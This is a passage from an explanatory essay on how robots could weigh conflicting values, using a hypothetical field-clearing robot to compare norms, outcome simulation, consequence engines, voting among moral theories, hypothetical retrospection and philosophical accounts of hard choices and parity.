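It also has to recognise whether a rule applies to what it sees. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a second version of the benchmark. When three leading models of the time read descriptions of risky situations, they identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of cases. In another test, models received a picture and a rule about a robot's body, such as a lifting limit of 20 kilograms, and had to point to objects that the robot could handle. Their violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent. Walter needs this judgement for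 the ability condition in all three norms. Both more time to reason and extra training on similar cases reduced the errors.

Newer models appear to do better. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following physical safety instructions, and describes a humanoid that stops when a person is nearby and resumes when the area is clear. Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark for the same release in July 2026. According to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, it includes a test of whether a model asks a human for help when it is uncertain. This is close to the permission norm, except that Walter should ask Oscar out of respect, even when it is quite sure that it can bin an orange ball.

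In November 2026, the company claimed 99.5 per cent resistance to disguised unsafe commands for a newer model. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) notes that this figure has no outside verification. Fixed-question tests of safety knowledge are also a limited guide to robots at work. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that a single action in a real setting can immediately change the risks.

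### Which community, and which situations?

Norms are attractive when a robot has to act quickly and people need to understand it. Walter can check a short list of conditions much faster than it could predict everyone's reactions, and Oscar can understand "it asks before it helps" without any training. Wilson and colleagues think that norms suit work where disrespect is especially damaging or where etiquette is part of the job, as in trades with strong traditions.

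They also see a disadvantage in norms, which can hide the assumptions about relationships and long-term benefits that justify them. During a toxic spill, a robot that waits for permission may let people come to harm. A designer can make a norm's purpose one of its conditions. The permission norm, for example, applies only when more trust is desirable. But more trust is desirable during a toxic spill too. To know that it should act without permission, the robot has to compare trust with safety, and the norm doesn't include that comparison.

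Communities also disagree. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model rejected cutting an egg because one of its rules protected living things. The researchers don't regard this as a simple error, since some people object to using animals for food. Another generated rule forbade the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most offices but might suit a healthcare facility. The researchers recommend editing the constitution for each setting. This works best when everyone in a setting has the same expectations. If Oscar and the spectators disagree about unrequested help, editing the rules for that field means choosing between them.

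This approach is hardest to apply in situations that no community has dealt with before, such as a robot working faster than its human teammate. People have had centuries to work out how a fast worker should treat a slow one, but very little time to work this out for machines. A norm copied from human teams is therefore a guess about how people will respond to a robot, and experiments can show that it is wrong. Where no norm exists yet, Walter needs another way to predict how Oscar and the next team would react to each option.

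## Simulate the outcomes and compare them without adding

A robot can try to predict people's reactions by mental simulation, running a model of the world and the people in it to see where each action would lead. Supporters of this approach want the robot to work out how an action affects each person and keep those results separate. The robot then compares the results by a vote or an argument, so it doesn't need an existing norm or a rule for converting minutes into dignity.

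### Walter's six end states

In Wilson and colleagues' ball-field example, when Walter has binned its last white ball, it simulates doing nothing, helping automatically and asking permission. If it asks, Walter helps if Oscar agrees, does nothing if he refuses and asks again if he doesn't respond. The branches lead to six end states, labelled A to F. In state A, Walter has helped automatically and the team finishes soonest. In state B, it has helped with Oscar's permission, which takes slightly longer. In state F, it has done nothing.

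One run shows only the short-term effects. To estimate the long-term effects, the robot repeats the simulation, starting each run from the end state of the last. If Walter always leaves the orange balls alone, then after one run Oscar expects a little more strongly that Walter will keep to its own balls. After many runs, he trusts it to do no more than he has told it to, and he can leave it unattended. Wilson and colleagues compare Oscar to a dog trainer who can leave a steak within the dog's reach. The minutes the team loses by ending in F instead of A also add up over these runs.

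Repetition also shows the drawback of inconsistency. If Walter helps automatically on some days and asks on others, the team works almost as fast as if Walter always helped automatically, but Oscar never learns what to expect. Walter cannot use this kind of trust to choose a habit, however, because any consistent habit produces it. Oscar could be certain that Walter will help without asking and still resent it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that solidarity also depends on how respected Oscar feels.

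### When the next team arrives late

Walter also has to allow for events outside its control. Wilson and colleagues add one to the simulation by letting the next team arrive either on time or late. They then describe how everyone would react to two of Walter's actions:

| Walter's action | Next team arrives | Next team's reaction | Oscar's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | On time | Appreciates the clear field | Glad to finish in time, a little sad not to have done his part alone |
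| Helps | Late | Appreciative or indifferent | Thinks the help was unnecessary and regrets it |
| Does nothing | On time | Annoyed | Embarrassed and guilty |
| Does nothing | Late, after Oscar has finished | None | Proud, and grateful that Walter let him finish |
| Does nothing | Late, but before Oscar has finished | Greatly annoyed | Guilty, and wishes he had had help |

Neither action is better in every case. In the earlier figures, Oscar needs nine minutes on his own and the next team's booking starts in six, so he can finish alone without delaying them only if they are at least three minutes late. Knowing how often that happens would help Walter but wouldn't settle the choice. If the team is that late one day in three, Walter still has to compare a one-in-three chance that Oscar is proud with a two-in-three chance that the team is annoyed and Oscar is embarrassed.

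Simulation makes the choice obvious if every action but one turns out badly. When each action has both good and bad results, Wilson and colleagues concede that the robot needs "some additional mechanism" to decide, and they suggest applying a norm to the simulated results. If the norm is to avoid irritating the other team, Walter should help. If the norm is to keep teammates' spirits up, they favour letting Oscar finish, because that offers the chance of the greatest reward. But Oscar feels proud in only one of the three outcomes and guilty in the other two, so a more cautious robot could apply the same norm and help.

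Simulation also takes time and energy. No robot can explore every sequence of actions and reactions, because there are too many and work, unlike a game of chess, has no definite end. Wilson and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid of simulation, norms and utilities. They expect simulation to be most useful where a norm might mislead the robot, as in a toxic spill. The proposal does not specify what Walter should do if a norm favours one action and the utilities favour another.

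### A robot that could not settle on whom to save

Some robots already simulate the consequences of their actions, though only for physical safety. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot with a "consequence engine", a program that simulates each possible move and scores the danger to everyone nearby. In the paper's example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a fall.

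| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here it goes right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. Adding the two scores gives the same answer, because going right totals 8 and standing still totals 10. But if a collision scored 6 instead of 4, going right would total 12, and a robot that added the scores would let her fall. A robot following the rule would still save her, because the rule ranks the human's safety above the robot's.

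The researchers tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for a human and could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. Twice a second, A's engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. If it predicted that H would fall into the hole, A drove towards H, and H's collision avoidance turned H away from the hole.

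On its own, A avoided the hole in every run, and when H was heading for the hole, A always saved it. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, so that both were in danger at about the same time. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, gives the results of 33 runs:

- A saved one of the two in 16 runs.
- A saved both in 3 runs.
- A saved neither in 14 runs.

A had enough time to save at least one robot. Videos of the failures showed A starting towards one robot, detecting the danger to the other, and turning round until it was too late to save either. Winfield calls this dithering, although he adds that the robot has no mind to make up. The engine compared the options again every half-second without storing its previous choice, so a tiny change could reverse A's direction. In the more successful runs, small differences in starting times and positions happened to put one robot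 ahead.

Winfield and colleagues decided not to give A a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. But even without knowing whose rescue mattered more, A could have picked one at random and kept going, which would probably have saved at least one of them far more often. Walter could have the same problem if it set off for the orange ball, turned back to ask Oscar, and set off again, because each change of direction would take time without protecting Oscar's dignity.

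The experiment was also not a pure test of comparing outcomes without adding, because the physical robot scored each move by adding a pull towards its goal to a stronger pull towards any robot in danger. The simple rule describes only what the designers wanted the robot to do.

### What later versions changed

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) replaced that combined score with an order of precedence. Their engine first keeps the actions that do the least harm to humans, then chooses from those the one that does the least harm to the robot. It still adds up harm within each group, so harming two people counts as worse than harming one, but no benefit to the robot can offset harm to a person.

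Model checking, which examines every possible run of a program, proved that the engine chooses an action it predicts will drop a human into the hole only if it predicts that every other action will do the same. Proving that a robot follows its priorities does not prove that it keeps people safe, however. In a simulated world of 25 squares, one of the two humans still fell into the hole 71.9 per cent of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner near its goal, which left the hole between it and that human. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can make a harmless move that leaves it with only harmful ones.

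Dennis and colleagues point out two other limits. Their engine cannot rank a disaster for the robot as worse than a trivial harm to a human, such as the robot coming slightly too close. It also judges an outcome the same way in every context.

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) added obedience to the robot's objectives. They used two humanoid NAO robots, one of which again stood in for a human. In four experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous place when left to itself, went there when the "human" ordered it to, and blocked the "human" from going there, even when this meant delaying an order. This version went back to combining the predicted outcomes into a single desirability score. If the human would be in danger, the score left out the robot's own safety and any order it had received.

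The robot also enforced a new action only if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This margin was meant to stop needless switching, the problem in 2014. But each of the four experiments involved only one "human", so they don't show whether the margin would have stopped the robot from dithering between two.

### Let each objective cast a vote

Engineers can avoid a combined score by letting each objective vote. Suppose Walter's simulation produces the outcomes in the original table, and speed, waiting, dignity and mood each have one vote between any two actions:

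| Comparison | Speed | Waiting | Dignity | Mood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask or help | Help | Tie | Ask | Ask | Ask wins 2 to 1 |
| Ask or leave | Ask | Ask | Leave | Ask | Ask wins 3 to 1 |

Asking first beats both alternatives. Like a ranking, the vote uses only the order of low, middle and high dignity.

A Borda count uses each objective's whole ranking. On each objective, an option scores the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) proposes such scores for combining the judgements of language models trained on different ethical theories. On the ball field, asking scores 0 for speed, 1 for waiting, 0 for dignity and 2 for mood, a total of 3. Helping totals 1 and leaving Oscar to it totals −4, so asking wins again.

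Suppose the designer splits speed into two objectives, finishing the job early and letting Oscar go home early. Helping at once is better for both, so asking and helping now tie 2 to 2 in the direct vote, though nothing has changed on the field or in Oscar's feelings. They also tie in the Borda count, because the extra objective gives helping two more points and asking none. If the designer instead split dignity into being consulted and feeling competent, asking would beat helping 3 to 1.

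The designer could restore the original result by giving each half of speed half a vote, but then she is choosing weights again. Equal votes are weights too, since giving four objectives one vote each gives speed a quarter of the total. Voting removes the need to measure dignity in minutes, but she still has to decide what counts as a separate objective.

Voting also doesn't account for the size of a gain. If asking took one second instead of a minute, helping would still be faster, so the vote for speed would still go to helping and count as much as before. Pairwise votes may not produce a winner. If three objectives rank three actions as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

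### Voting among moral theories

Researchers have tried to fix some of these faults in a related problem, where a designer doesn't know which moral theory is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give each theory a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it. If the theories share a scale, the robot can multiply each theory's score by its credence and add the results. Otherwise, each theory should still influence the decision in proportion to its credence, regardless of how large its scores are.

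Their main examples are utilitarianism, which judges actions by the well-being they produce, and deontology, which judges them by rules and often treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. The table shows how they score one version of the trolley problem, where X people are standing on the main track:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
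| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program has the same budget of votes to use for or against actions, and the robot multiplies the votes by the theory's credence. The programs learn to vote tactically, so each puts all its votes on the action its theory ranks highest. The robot therefore pushes the man or does nothing, depending on which theory has the higher credence, and never chooses the compromise of diverting the trolley. In the classic version of the problem, with one person on the side track, the number of people on the main track did not affect the result. That number began to matter when the robot faced two trolley problems in a row, because each program could then gain by saving votes for the more important one.

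Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from each theory's scores. The robot chooses the action *a* with the highest total of

*C*ᵢ · (*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

over all theories *i*. Here *C*ᵢ is the credence, *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the theory's score for the action and everything that follows it, μᵢ is the theory's average score for the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely its scores vary across the decisions the robot faces. Dividing by σᵢ stops a theory from gaining influence just by using larger numbers. This method does choose the compromise when the credences are close, and it takes account of how many people are in danger.

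But adding an action that both theories rank last can change the result. In the classic trolley problem, with five people on the main track and a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, utilitarianism scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −5, while deontology scores them at −1 and 0. If this is the robot's only decision, diverting wins by 0.2 to −0.2. Adding a doomsday button, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10, spreads the utilitarian scores so widely that the gap of four between diverting and doing nothing shrinks to 0.03 when divided by that spread. The deontological gap, which favors doing nothing, is 0.22. Doing nothing therefore wins after the gaps are multiplied by the credences.

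The weighted sum on the ball field had the same fault when the designer rescaled its columns to include an option that Walter would never choose. Ecoffet and Lehman explain why this fault is hard to avoid. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting system without random choices can meet two reasonable conditions only if one voter always gets its way. The first is that the system never chooses an action when every voter prefers another. The second is that adding an irrelevant option never changes the choice between the others. Variance voting meets only the first. The doomsday button did not affect Nash voting's choices in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman have no proof that irrelevant options never will.

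Variance voting is itself a weighted sum, in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by σᵢ. Such a sum is easier to defend for theories than for Walter's objectives. Someone can be 60 per cent confident that utilitarianism is true and use that confidence to set its weight. Walter's designer is sure that dignity and speed both matter, so her "credences" would just be measures of their importance.

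### Judge an action by looking back

Theories can also supply objections to an action instead of votes for one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed hypothetical retrospection, in which a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its foreseeable outcomes and asks whether the decision was right given what they knew at the time. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will later regret missing the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it has less reason for regret, because it took a reasonable risk.

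Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, turn this into a planning method. They reject a single utility partly because it allows unwelcome sums. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, for instance, ten injuries are as bad as a death. Their model, the Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, is a list of eight things, ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *s*₀, *H*, *M*, *C*, *L*⟩:

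- *S*, *A* and *P* are the states, actions and probabilities of an ordinary Markov decision process.
- *s*₀ is the starting state, and *H* is the number of steps before the problem ends.
- *M* is the set of moral theories.
- *C* is the set of moral considerations, which are the facts the theories judge. One consideration might record well-being as a number, and another might record only whether someone broke the law.
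- *L* ranks the theories and allows ties.

The planner first removes every policy that another policy dominates. For each possible outcome of each remaining policy, it constructs an argument that the policy was right. An argument for one policy attacks an argument for another if, by the standard of a single theory, the other policy both turned out worse and was already expected to do worse, so bad luck alone does not justify an attack. If the theories are ranked, an attack is blocked when the attacked policy is better under a higher-ranked theory. The planner then chooses the policy with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is how likely the policy is to end in an outcome whose argument is under attack.

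Their main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. A delivery will arrive in two hours. In each hour that Hal waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying, so he survives both hours with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, the probabilities are:

| Result of stealing | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
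| Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

Stealing at once has an expected utility of −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5, and waiting has an expected utility of 0.84 × −10 = −8.4. Hal could also wait an hour and then steal, but this gives −8 and still breaks the law, so stealing at once dominates it. Stealing at once is therefore the best option under utilitarianism, while waiting is the best option under a theory that forbids any theft.

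Suppose the two theories have equal rank. If Hal waits and dies, utilitarianism supports an attack from the outcome in which he steals and both live. The outcomes in which he waits and dies have a total probability of 0.84. If he waits and survives, there is nothing to regret. The theory against theft supports an attack on every outcome of stealing, including the one where both live, and those outcomes have a total probability of 1. Waiting has the lower non-acceptability, so Hal should wait.

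The rule against theft would therefore prevail even if stealing were certain to save Hal and do Carla no harm. All the outcomes of stealing would still be under attack, so waiting would win, although Hal would probably die. The designer can prevent this by ranking utilitarianism higher, which blocks the attacks on stealing, but then that ranking determines the choice.

The scores also depend on how attacks are counted. The calculation above follows the caption to the paper's diagram and adds the probabilities of the attacked outcomes. The formula in the paper's text instead multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on it. Waiting still scores 0.84, but stealing scores 3, because all three possible histories of waiting attack every outcome of stealing. Under that formula, listing the same theory twice doubles its attacks, so the vote-splitting problem returns.

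Kolker and colleagues also tested a longer version with ten-minute steps, in which Hal had a 20 per cent chance of arrest if he went to Carla's house, and could leave money for the insulin. One theory counted only Hal's well-being and another only Carla's. With the theories ranked equally, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's theory ranked first, Hal had to stay at home. Adding a rule against theft at equal rank raised the non-acceptability of stealing to 0.237, but the planner still chose it. This probably differs from the short version partly because Hal often dies before he can steal anything, and those outcomes don't break the rule. The planner took less than a tenth of a second, but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. The researchers recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

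In the ball field example, waiting and dignity can serve as the method's two theories. Asking first dominates helping at once on both, so Walter has to choose between asking and leaving Oscar to it. Suppose the next team has a 60 per cent chance of arriving on time, and otherwise arrives after Oscar has finished. Dignity attacks every outcome of asking, so asking has a non-acceptability of 1. Waiting attacks leaving Oscar to it only if the team arrives on time, so that option has a non-acceptability of 0.6, and Walter chooses it. He would make the same choice if the chance were 99 per cent, or if the team had to wait thirty minutes instead of three, because an attack records that one outcome is worse than another but not by how much.

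Kolker and colleagues offer an extension that would change this answer. It gives the robot an ordinary goal and a budget for reaching it. For example, a system that manages a company's investments could not bankrupt the company by giving to charity. With a budget of six minutes to clear the field, Walter could not leave Oscar to it, because clearing the field would then take nine minutes. Walter would ask first, but only because the designer had set a time limit.

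## Accept that some choices have no best option

A robot that counts votes or arguments still picks a single winner, even when a different way of counting would produce a different one. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to require a winner. If the choice between "Ask first" and "Help at once" is hard, a method that always finds a best option misrepresents the values at stake. The robot should recognise when a choice is hard, and its designers have to decide separately what it does next.

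### Four explanations of a hard choice

Philosophers who accept that hard choices feel different from ties still disagree about what makes them hard. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) compares Mozart and Michelangelo to sort the explanations. Neither seems more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Michelangelo would still not seem more creative than Mozart.

| Explanation | Is one better, or are they equal? | Consequence for Walter's designer |
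|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (Donald Regan) | Yes, but we don't know which | Look for more information |
| Incomparability (Joseph Raz) | No, and they do not compare in any other way | No comparison can justify either action |
| Vagueness (John Broome) | It is indeterminate | Draw a line somewhere |
| Parity (Ruth Chang) | No, but a fourth relation holds | Neither action wins, but a large enough improvement would change that |

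Regan, Raz and Broome all assume that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis. She asks us to imagine people who recognise only "better" and "worse". They would overlook equality and conclude that two equally good things are incomparable. Chang thinks nearly everyone has overlooked parity in the same way.

She argues by elimination. She first uses the small-improvement test to show that in some pairs, neither option is better and the two are not equal. She then argues that some of these pairs are still comparable, and finally that they are not just borderline cases of "better".

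### The chaining argument

The claim that such pairs are comparable rests on Chang's chaining argument, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the argument, a line of sculptors starts with Michelangelo, and each is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that if two very different things are comparable, a small change in one respect cannot make them incomparable. Mozart is therefore also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo.

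The same argument applies to the ball field. If "Help at once" took ten minutes, it would clearly be worse than "Ask first", which takes five. We can then shorten it one second at a time until it takes four minutes. If no single second can make the two actions incomparable, they are still comparable at four minutes. If neither is better then and they are not equal, some fourth relation must hold between them.

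Arguments by small steps are risky. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet losing all of them does. Similarly, no single second seems to turn "worse" into "not worse", but the change happens somewhere between ten minutes and four. Chang therefore needs a reason to trust small steps in arguments about whether two things are comparable, and several philosophers have argued that she doesn't have one. If they are right, hard choices still exist, but Raz's explanation of them is as good as hers.

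### Could it all be vagueness?

Chang admits that her argument resembles the puzzle about baldness, and Broome thinks the resemblance is the whole explanation. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes his method. Applied here, the method uses "Ask first" as a fixed standard and lines up versions of "Help at once" from slowest to fastest. The slow ones are worse than asking, the fast ones are better, and between them is a zone where it is not true that either option is better. If the zone contains only one version, that version is exactly as good as asking. If it contains several, the claims "helping is better" and "asking is better" are either both false, which Broome calls hard indeterminacy, or neither true nor false, which he calls soft indeterminacy.

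Broome argues that the zone is soft, using a "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. If the zone were hard, its edge should still be blurred, because "better" is vague. There should then be versions of helping for which it is false that asking is better but unclear whether helping is better. But the collapsing principle implies that helping is better in each of these cases, which would make the edge sharp, so Broome concludes that there is no hard zone.

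The current encyclopedia entry describes the principle as controversial and cites several counterexamples. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also questions Broome's argument and presents a formal model in which some comparisons are vague and others are incommensurable.

In a later essay, *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies that hard choices leave a "resolutional remainder", meaning that the question stays open even after we stipulate an answer. Once we stipulate that a borderline man counts as bald, there is nothing more to discover about whether he is, but we could stipulate that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and still wonder how they compare. Walter's designer could likewise declare that helping in four minutes beats asking, and still wonder whether it does. A defender of vagueness could answer that people also keep arguing about borderline cases of "cruel" or "fair",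 so an open question does not prove that there is a fourth relation.

### What parity would ask of a robot

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), apply this debate to robots and make four claims:

1. Options in a hard choice are still comparable in principle.
2. Differences in value do not match differences in the facts that a robot measures.
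3. Parity would be especially difficult for robots because it is not transitive.
4. Robots cannot resolve hard choices by committing themselves to an option.

Their first claim is that hard choices differ from senseless comparisons. Nobody can say whether the number 54 is tastier than the colour green, because neither has a taste. Comparing Walter's actions makes sense, because helping and asking are both ways to treat a teammate and finish a job. A hard choice therefore need not stop a robot from acting.

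The second claim holds whether or not parity exists. A person's first car is very useful, but the tenth is hardly useful. A lie may be wrong in ordinary life but good play in a game of bluffing. A teacher gives many different essays the same letter grade. Walter could likewise count the balls it has taken from Oscar's side, but the count wouldn't show how much each one hurt Oscar's pride. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that robots need people's evaluations in their training data as well as descriptions.

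Being on a par is not transitive, which means that A can be on a par with B, and B with C, without A being on a par with C. Michelangelo may be on a par with Mozart, and Mozart with a slightly improved Michelangelo, but the improved Michelangelo is better than the original. A robot therefore cannot sort its options into groups whose members are all on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren expect that it would have to learn from data about pairs of options, which would be far more complex than data about single options.

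They present this as a special problem for Chang's theory, but the rival theories largely share it. If Mozart is incomparable with both versions of Michelangelo, incomparability isn't transitive either, and the same goes for indeterminacy about which is better. Any robot that represents hard choices has to handle this pattern, whatever its designer calls it.

Chang thinks that when the facts of a hard choice no longer favour either option, a person can commit herself to one and so create a new reason for it, much as a promise creates a reason to do what one promised. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply, in their fourth claim, that a robot lacks the kind of authority over its own life that makes a promise binding. It may end up doing one thing rather than another, but this gives nobody a new reason to do it.

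A designer cannot easily make the commitment for the robot. If she programs Walter always to prefer asking, Walter no longer recognises the choice as hard, and a new hard choice may then arise between asking and an improved version of helping. She may also lack the right to decide. Only the chair can run a meeting, and someone who rigs a voting machine has exercised power over an election without casting anyone's vote. The robot's user is in a better position to make the commitment, but a robot that acts by itself is not carrying out the user's individual choices. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that other people affected by a robot should perhaps have a say too.

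### Why an optimiser misses hard choices

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) examines how engineers build decision-making software and distinguishes two problems. The Identification Problem is that current AI agents cannot tell a hard choice from a clear preference or a tie. The Resolution Problem is that even an agent that could identify a hard choice would have no way to think it through and come to prefer one option.

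A weighted sum misses hard choices because it assumes completeness. A Pareto set can keep several options, but it can do so even when the choice is easy. In Wang's example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, neither option dominates because only one comes with cake, yet nobody finds the choice hard. A Pareto set also doesn't distinguish equally good options from incommensurable ones. It would be the same whether a shopper was indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or found them incommensurable.

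Measures of a program's confidence don't identify hard choices either. If Walter's software gives asking and helping a probability of 50 per cent each, it may lack information, it may have found a tie, or the choice may be hard. Wang also discounts a language model's statement that a choice is hard, arguing that the model is predicting what people would say and has no stake in the outcome.

According to Wang, the failure to identify hard choices causes three problems:

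- Blockage: ethics experts could agree completely about which values matter and still hold that no precise set of weights is correct. An agent that needs one precise set cannot match their view.
- Untrustworthiness: people may distrust an agent that never finds any choice hard. Wang compares it to a young man in wartime France, described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Had he found this easy, we would think something was wrong with him.
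- Unreliability: if someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, she may prefer it, she may have picked arbitrarily, or she may have formed a preference while deliberating. Her choice alone does not tell an AI system which.

The blockage problem may do less damage than its name suggests. If the experts would accept either asking or helping, a robot with one acceptable set of weights does nothing they object to. It does wrongly treat the other action as a mistake, which matters when the robot corrects a person or could have let someone else decide. The untrustworthiness problem rests on a thought experiment about a man, and Wang offers no evidence that people react to robots the same way. Wang also concedes that people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions for them without expecting the programs to find anything hard.

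Before Wang, Bryce Goodman argued in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that hard choices limit what decision-making AI can do, and Chang later took up his argument. Goodman also applied it to fairness, holding that people have to decide which idea of fairness an algorithm should follow. Wang agrees that current systems overlook hard choices but thinks Goodman examined too few kinds of machine learning. Wang also thinks that neither Goodman nor Chang explained why a machine needs to recognise hard choices or how it could.

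### A panel of weights that must agree

Wang suggests using an ensemble, a group of models that work on the same problem. Each model weights the objectives slightly differently, and each set of weights is a permissible way to trade them off. The agent prefers an option if every model ranks it highest; otherwise, the choice is hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members rank the options differently.

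Wang did not build such a system, but Walter's choice shows how it would work. One set of weights could give more to dignity (0.6 for time, 0.1 for waiting, 0.25 for dignity and 0.05 for mood) and another more to speed (0.75 for time, 0.1 for waiting, 0.1 for dignity and 0.05 for mood). On the time scale used earlier, anything faster than four minutes scores above 1.

| Walter's action | Dignity-minded total | Speed-minded total |
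|---|---|---|
| Ask first (5 minutes) | 0.755 | 0.800 |
| Help at once (4 minutes) | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Help at once, 12 seconds faster | 0.749 | 0.905 |
| Help at once, 30 seconds faster | 0.785 | 0.950 |
| Leave Oscar to it (9 minutes) | 0.250 | 0.100 |

The two sets rank asking and helping differently, so the choice is hard. Making help 12 seconds faster improves it under both sets, but it still beats asking under only one. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern. When help is 30 seconds faster, it beats asking under both sets and the choice is easy. "Leave Oscar to it" always ranks last under both sets, so Walter can rule it out, although it belongs to the Pareto set.

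Asking is worth up to 75 seconds of extra work under the dignity-minded weights and up to 30 under the speed-minded weights, so the choice is hard when the question adds between 30 and 75 seconds. If it adds only two seconds, asking is better under both sets of weights, although it doesn't dominate.

The panel also eases Laitinen and Sahlgren's worry about data. Walter stores two totals for each action and uses them to work out which pairs are hard to compare, so nobody has to label the pairs. The panel still reproduces the failure of transitivity, since ordinary help and faster help are both hard to compare with asking, yet faster help is better than ordinary help.

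Walter has to keep the two totals separate. If it recorded only a range for each action, ordinary help would run from 0.725 to 0.875 and faster help from 0.749 to 0.905. These ranges overlap, so the robot could not tell from them that faster help is better on both sets. In *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), Chang proves mathematically that intervals of value cannot represent parity. She might also reject the panel, because it explains a hard choice as a conflict between complete rankings, whereas she thinks parity is a relation between the options themselves.

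### Who chooses the permitted weights?

The panel's results depend on which sets of weights the designer admits. If she adds the earlier set that put 0.7 on dignity, which ranks leaving Oscar alone first, each of the three actions ranks first under at least one set, and the panel rules out nothing in the Pareto set. If she admits every possible set of positive weights, one action beats another unanimously only when it dominates it. If she admits a single set, the panel becomes an ordinary weighted sum. The designer's choice of how wide to make the panel therefore determines how often Walter faces a hard choice.

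Wang calls the weights "permissible" but doesn't explain who decides which weights are. A designer could use the weights that different ethical traditions support, or ask Oscar, the next team and the organisers for one set each. With the second method, if Oscar's weights favour asking and the organisers' weights favour helping, Walter has found a conflict between people, each of whom may find the choice easy. Wang intends the panel for a different case, in which everyone agrees that several sets of weights are acceptable.

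Requiring the whole panel to agree also means that one eccentric set of weights can make nearly every choice hard. The cutoff between hard and easy is also sharp. The choice is hard if asking adds 74 seconds and easy if it adds 76, although that difference is no more meaningful than the third decimal place in a weighted sum. A range of weights is easier to defend than a single set because a designer can be more confident that it contains the right answer, but she still has to say exactly where the range ends.

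### Can an optimiser learn incomplete preferences?

Wang claims that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. This is true of an agent that maximises a single reward, but it is too broad as a claim about optimisers in general, because Wang's ensemble consists entirely of optimisers and is supposed to identify hard choices.

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues described a working method for the same purpose. Their robot learns from choices in which a person may pick more than one option. In one simulation, a person has two utilities and chooses among points on a scale from 1 to 9. She picks only 6.8 when offered 2.8 and 6.8, because it is better on both utilities. When the options are 5.2 and 6.8, she picks both, because 6.8 is better on the first utility (9.47 against 9.1) and 5.2 is better on the second (8.88 against 3.05). The program recovered both utilities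 from 100 such choices, up to changes of scale that leave all the choices the same.

Each of these utilities is a complete way of ranking the options, like one member of Wang's panel, rather than a raw objective. The objection about the cake therefore doesn't apply to the method, since every permissible ranking would put preventing the Holocaust first.

With more than two options, the designer also has to choose a rule for the shortlist. One rule keeps every option that no other option beats on all the utilities. A stricter rule keeps only options that score highest on at least one utility. In the earlier example, with two extreme options and a compromise that scores 0.4 on both utilities, the first rule keeps all three options and the stricter one drops the compromise.

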